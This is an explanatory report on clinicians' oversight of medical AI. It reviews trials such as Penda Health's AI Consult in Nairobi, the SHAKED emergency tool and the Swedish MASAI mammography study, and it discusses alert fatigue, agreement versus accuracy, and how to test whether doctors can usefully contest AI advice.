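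In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its true effect was 50 percentage points. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards the physicians rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| True effect | 50 | 0 |
| "High" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
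| "Low" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effect they saw in "high" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effect they saw in "low" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, some patients went without treatment because of the false labels. On average, physicians withheld a useful drug from 13 of the 30 "low" patients, which would mean about seven fewer recoveries, compared with fewer than two among the "high" patients.

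But the physicians had weaker evidence against the labels than the design suggests. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 "high" and 17 "low" patients. With groups that small, the margin of error for the difference in recovery rates is about 28 percentage points either way, so even a physician who kept perfect records could not have ruled out a moderate difference. It was partly reasonable for them to keep trusting the labels, especially as nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental.

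The second experiment is stronger evidence that participants misjudged the drug. Taking all 60 patients together, the margin was about 23 points, enough to see that the drug's effect was far below 50. In both experiments, participants' rating for "high" patients was close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. They may have judged the drug by how many treated patients got better, without comparing them with the untreated.

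The paper acknowledges that the task was artificial. The physicians had no history, examination or laboratory results, and they saw the label before they decided. The study therefore shows little about doctors who can examine their patients, but it suggests that hospitals shouldn't rely on individual doctors to discover a system's faults from experience. Pooling the records of 40 such physicians would cut the 28-point margin of error to less than five points.

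### The case for keeping it

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, disputes the essay's evidence and its view of medicine. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports his objections that many of the studies are unblinded simulations, that some contradict the essay's thesis, and that most patients in practice can't communicate effectively with language models. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he also says that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast is about the next four years.

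Emanuel and colleagues concede part of this. According to Medical Economics, they acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated examinations and that a few recent studies found physicians as good as AI or better. In one of the comparisons they cite, the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Both sides also have interests at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, which Neal Khosla runs, while the AMA represents the doctors whose authority is in question.

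The sharpest disagreement is over who collects the facts. Robert Wachter, a physician whose book *A Giant Leap* the essay criticises, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a curated set of facts. But he argues that patients usually don't know which details matter, and cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less well when laypeople prompted it. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who object that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness and point to 461 real visits in which AI interviewed patients by structured chat. The physicians had access to the AI's treatment recommendations, but their own were still worse.

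The running case partly supports each side. An AI that interviewed the breathless woman might well have learned about her postponed operation, but it could not have listened to her chest with a stethoscope. Whether a doctor's final say helps may therefore depend on what he can find out that the system can't, which may be very little in a chat about blood pressure tablets.

Doctors catch some errors, such as the fever that GPT-4 attributed to a patient in the Tool to Teammate trial. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 language models still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing, and treats this as a reason to keep physicians involved. That follows only if physicians can fill in the missing information or do better without it. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji gives a different reason for caution,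 drawn from decades of work on improving the quality of care. Researchers in that field distinguish carrying out a process well from improving patients' outcomes, and most of the essay's evidence concerns the process.

Accountability is another argument for giving doctors the final say, since a harmed patient needs someone who must answer for the harm. The AMA's October framework for AI agents would assign responsibility by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. By that standard, a doctor with real authority over the decision is accountable, but one whose authority is only nominal mostly isn't. But a hospital or vendor could also answer for the harm and pay compensation, without a doctor reviewing each decision. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, by Khosla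 and a co-author, accepts that doctors assisted by AI may deliver good care and rejects only the rule that they must always have the final say.

Patients mostly want doctors to keep final authority. In a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults, reported by HealthDay, 56% were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could override them (margin of error 1.7 points). Only 9% wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review. Doctors underestimated how comfortable patients were with AI decisions they could override, as just 36% thought most of their patients would be.

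These preferences matter whether or not overrides improve accuracy, because patients who distrust a service may avoid it. But the answers about X-rays and MRI scans suggest that patients assume the override works. 53% were comfortable with AI reviewing their images if a doctor could overrule it, and 52% with a doctor making the decision with AI's help. 13% were comfortable with no doctor involved. Patients seem to find a doctor who can overrule AI as reassuring as one who makes the decision, so a hospital that offers this reassurance should check how often its doctors have time to step in.

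## Results from clinical practice

Most of the experiments described so far used written cases. In a working clinic, researchers can measure whether clinicians use the tool, whether they change decisions because of it, whether they make fewer errors, and whether patients end up healthier. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the next. If the breathless woman's doctor reads the AI's advice and orders the scan, he has used the tool and changed his decision. But the scan may have been a mistake, because the knee operation never took place, and even a justified scan might leave her no better off than the blood test would have.

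### AI Consult in Nairobi

The largest tests in live primary care come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) evaluated AI Consult, software that sends the visit notes to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the medications. The reply takes about three seconds and appears as a traffic light.

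| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | Carries on |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | Opens the comment or ignores it |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | Must read and acknowledge a pop-up, then changes the decision or keeps it |

The clinician makes the final decision in every case. Penda first tried a version of the check that clinicians had to request, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so Penda moved the check earlier.

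From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the others, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 records on a five-point scale, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

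The error rates below follow from the reductions and the numbers needed to treat that Korom and colleagues report for the main study period.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% |

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same diagnosis, their kappa was 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. At these error rates, they agreed in about two thirds of visits, compared with 57% expected by chance. Because the raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreement probably hid part of its effect. But the disagreement also makes it hard to believe that half of all treatment plans were really wrong.

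The raters also saw only the written record. If a clinician examined a child's chest but didn't write it down, the raters could count that as an error, and a reminder to write it down would seem to have prevented an error. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the records instead, the reduction in treatment errors was larger (21.5%), but its ratings might be biased towards notes that a related model had helped to shape.

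In phone calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. This difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### A trial that followed patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reported a second trial at Penda with a patient outcome as its main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research.

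The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not statistically significant.

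The AI group had a higher failure rate than the control group in the raw figures but a lower one after adjustment, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

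Experts who reviewed 2,000 records rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans higher than the control group's, with about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating. But the groups did not differ in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Clinicians could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so some of the higher-rated records may contain text written by the AI.

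Two weeks may also be too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect. Treating it could help the child for decades without preventing a treatment failure in the first 14 days. But one clinician's account can't show how often this happens.

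The control group may also have been unusually well prepared. Penda's earlier study gave AI Consult to half its clinicians until four days before the trial began, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from it.

### When clinicians ignored the alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many unimportant ones. Penda encountered it during testing, when acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of a half-written note and set off another. Engineers fixed this, and the team relaxed the standard for incomplete histories. Even so, at the start of the 2025 study, about 45% of visits in the AI group began with a red alert.

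Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last alert was still red when the visit ended. At first this was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had changed few decisions. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told each one how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 12.7% after these measures began.

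This success put clinicians' independence at some risk. The ranking counted every alert left red as a failure, but the physicians found no diagnostic error in 54% of the visits where the diagnosis alert stayed red. By the end, the 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates left no alerts red. They may have either corrected every real problem or stopped disagreeing with the alerts.

The 2026 trial added no incentives, and clinicians often did not follow the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, then judged whether the clinician's response was justified. The counts in Agweyu and colleagues' flow diagram imply the following split.

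| Clinician's response to the alert | Alerts | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it in part | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

On these figures, clinicians who rejected a red alert were usually wrong, which supports critics of giving doctors the last word. However, the panel may have been too harsh if it judged only from what the clinicians had recorded. A clinician might have skipped a test because the patient couldn't afford it or refused it. If clinicians had been required to give a reason for each override, even in a single line, the panel could have distinguished these cases from carelessness.

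The panel considered only 42 of the 1,000 alerts unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. This low rate is good for patients, but it leaves few cases for studying whether clinicians resist bad advice.

Some developers try to make alerts more persuasive, which helps patients only if the alerts are right. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that adding a language model to COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction system, made emergency clinicians more willing to accept it and did not delay antibiotics.

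### Use that fades during a shift

A tool that doctors must choose to open doesn't interrupt them, but they may stop opening it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, published in *Nature Medicine*. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool.

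Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (95% interval 17% to 38%). If a doctor had a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift and the effect stayed constant, the chance would be 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil attributes the decline over a shift to fatigue. Doctors may also have had less time as the department filled up, or more patients whose diagnosis was already clear.

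Errors in the advice don't seem to explain the decline, since reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. The odds of doctors using the tool were about three times as high when they needed a radiology consultation, so they may have been choosing the cases where they expected it to help.

Patients spent an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with SHAKED, but this could be due to chance. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports that the developers had claimed larger improvements, saying SHAKED cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. Comparing a department before and after it introduces a tool can include the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

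Neither time in the department nor waiting time measures patients' health. The falling use also matters for contestability, because a tired doctor who never opens the advice can't dispute, correct or learn from it. The hospital could switch to pop-ups, but that would risk alert fatigue.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Hospitals can easily count how often doctors and an AI agree, so they may use agreement as a measure of quality. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 102,059 virtual primary care encounters. The AI's list of diagnoses included the clinician's final diagnosis in 84.2% of encounters and ranked it first in 60.9%.

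The 84.2% measures agreement between the AI's list and the clinician's choice, not the AI's accuracy. The clinician's choice may have been wrong, and the clinician could see the list before choosing. A doctor who always picked the AI's first suggestion would agree with it 100% of the time, however often it was wrong.

Agreement between a doctor and an AI can rise while the doctor's accuracy falls. Suppose that they diagnose the same 100 patients separately. They give the same right answer for 70 and the same wrong answer for five. Only the doctor is right about 12, only the AI is right about five, and they give different wrong answers for the other eight. They therefore agree on 75 patients, and the doctor is right about 82. If the doctor then switched to the AI's answer whenever they disagreed, they would agree on all 100 patients, but the doctor would be right about only 75.

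Once the doctor sees the AI's answers, he readily switches to them. He switches in all five cases where only the AI was right, 10 of the 12 where only he was right, and six of the eight where both were wrong. Agreement rises from 75% to 96%, but his accuracy falls from 82% to 77%. A hospital that tracked only agreement would think the system was working better.

Disagreements between AI and physicians are more informative if someone independent judges them. Reviewers did this for 461 urgent care visits, which Ba Srada and colleagues describe and Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite in defence of autonomous AI. The AI's recommendation was better in 20.8% of visits and the physician's in 11.3%. Always following the AI would have improved recommendations on average but worsened them for about one patient in nine. The comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the researchers left out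 cases in which the AI had low confidence, and the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI.

### One radiologist or two

The strongest evidence on a health-related outcome comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to a procedure in which AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

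The final results concern interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The AI procedure was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. This does not establish that AI prevented interval cancers, since the counts were only about 82 and 93.

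Other results favour AI more clearly.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had fewer invasive and large interval cancers, according to Epocrates, which also gives the sensitivity and specificity. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier analyses found radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and the number of cancers detected rose by 29%.

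Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, or about 80 more, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some women will benefit from earlier treatment, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

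MASAI did not test deferral based on uncertainty. A risk score estimates how likely a woman is to have cancer, while an uncertainty estimate indicates how far that score might be wrong. Suppose the software gives two women a 0.5% risk. The first has an ordinary mammogram, and her true risk is plausibly between 0.3% and 0.8%. The second has an implant of a kind that was rare in the training data, and her true risk could be from 0.1% to 15%. A rule based on risk sends both mammograms to one radiologist, whereas a rule based on uncertainty would send the second woman's to two. A mammogram showing an obvious tumour would have a high risk score and little uncertainty.

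A low score can also be wrong. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI tested on past mammograms gave 26 of 1,254 cancers the lowest of ten scores. Radiologists had also missed 23 of those 26 at screening, so a second human reader might not have helped much.

The MASAI trial compared whole workflows. The AI and control groups differed both in how many radiologists read the images and in whether those radiologists saw the AI's marks. The better detection could have come from the marks, from closer attention to high-risk images, or from both. MASAI supports adopting the complete procedure, but it doesn't show whether radiologists were good at rejecting false marks.

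*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. The score could therefore trigger a discussion without influencing the first readings.

### How to test contestability itself

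None of these studies, and none of the six in Ba Srada and colleagues' review, randomly assigned clinicians in live care to work with or without a contestability feature, such as editable reasoning, a display of uncertainty or logged disputes. Comparing AI Consult with no AI can show whether the whole tool helps, but not whether being able to dispute it makes any difference.

To isolate the effect of a feature, a study needs to give both groups the same model, the same advice at the same moment and the same freedom to override it, and vary only the feature.

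| Feature | Control group | Test group |
|---|---|---|
| Editable reasoning | Sees the reasons but can't change them | Can correct a reason and see the advice recalculated |
| Display of uncertainty | Sees the advice alone | Also sees how uncertain it is and why |
| Logged dispute | Can dismiss the advice | Can also record a reason, which a reviewer reads and answers |

The first comparison would fit the case of the breathless woman's doctor. He would learn in either group that the advice depends on a knee operation, but he could delete the operation and see the estimated risk fall from 30% to 12% only if he were in the test group. If doctors in the control group ignored the faulty advice as often as those in the test group, the editing tool would have had no effect on doctors' decisions.

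Doctors in both groups should record a provisional diagnosis before they see the advice, at least for a random sample of patients. Researchers can then calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Reviewers who don't know which group the doctor was in should decide whether the doctor or the AI was right, using what later happened to the patient as well as the notes. The low agreement among the physicians in the 2025 Penda study suggests that reviewers also need stricter criteria.

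The trial must include enough cases in which the AI is wrong, and such cases are rare. To detect an increase in relative self-reliance from 60% to 75% with the usual 80% power, each group needs about 150 cases in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. If 4.2% of alerts are wrong, as in the Penda trial, and the doctor starts with the right answer in half of those cases, researchers would have to review about 7,200 alerts in each group. Decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar, and adjusting for this as the Penda trial did raises the number to nearly 11,000.

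Researchers can't ethically shorten the trial by deliberately giving clinicians dangerous advice about real patients. They could run the model without showing clinicians its output, collect its real mistakes, and then present those mistakes to the same clinicians in simulated cases. The simulation would measure how well clinicians resist wrong advice, and the live trial would measure use, delays and patients' health.

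If a doctor's logged dispute leads the hospital to repair the booking software, patients in a trial's control group benefit too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. To measure the benefit of such repairs, researchers would have to randomise whole hospitals, each with its own copy of the system, because randomising individual doctors would capture only the effect on their own decisions.

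Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths at clinics like Penda's. A single feature probably affects health less than the whole tool does, so a first trial would more realistically aim to show fewer errors. It would also check that doctors keep using the feature late in a shift.
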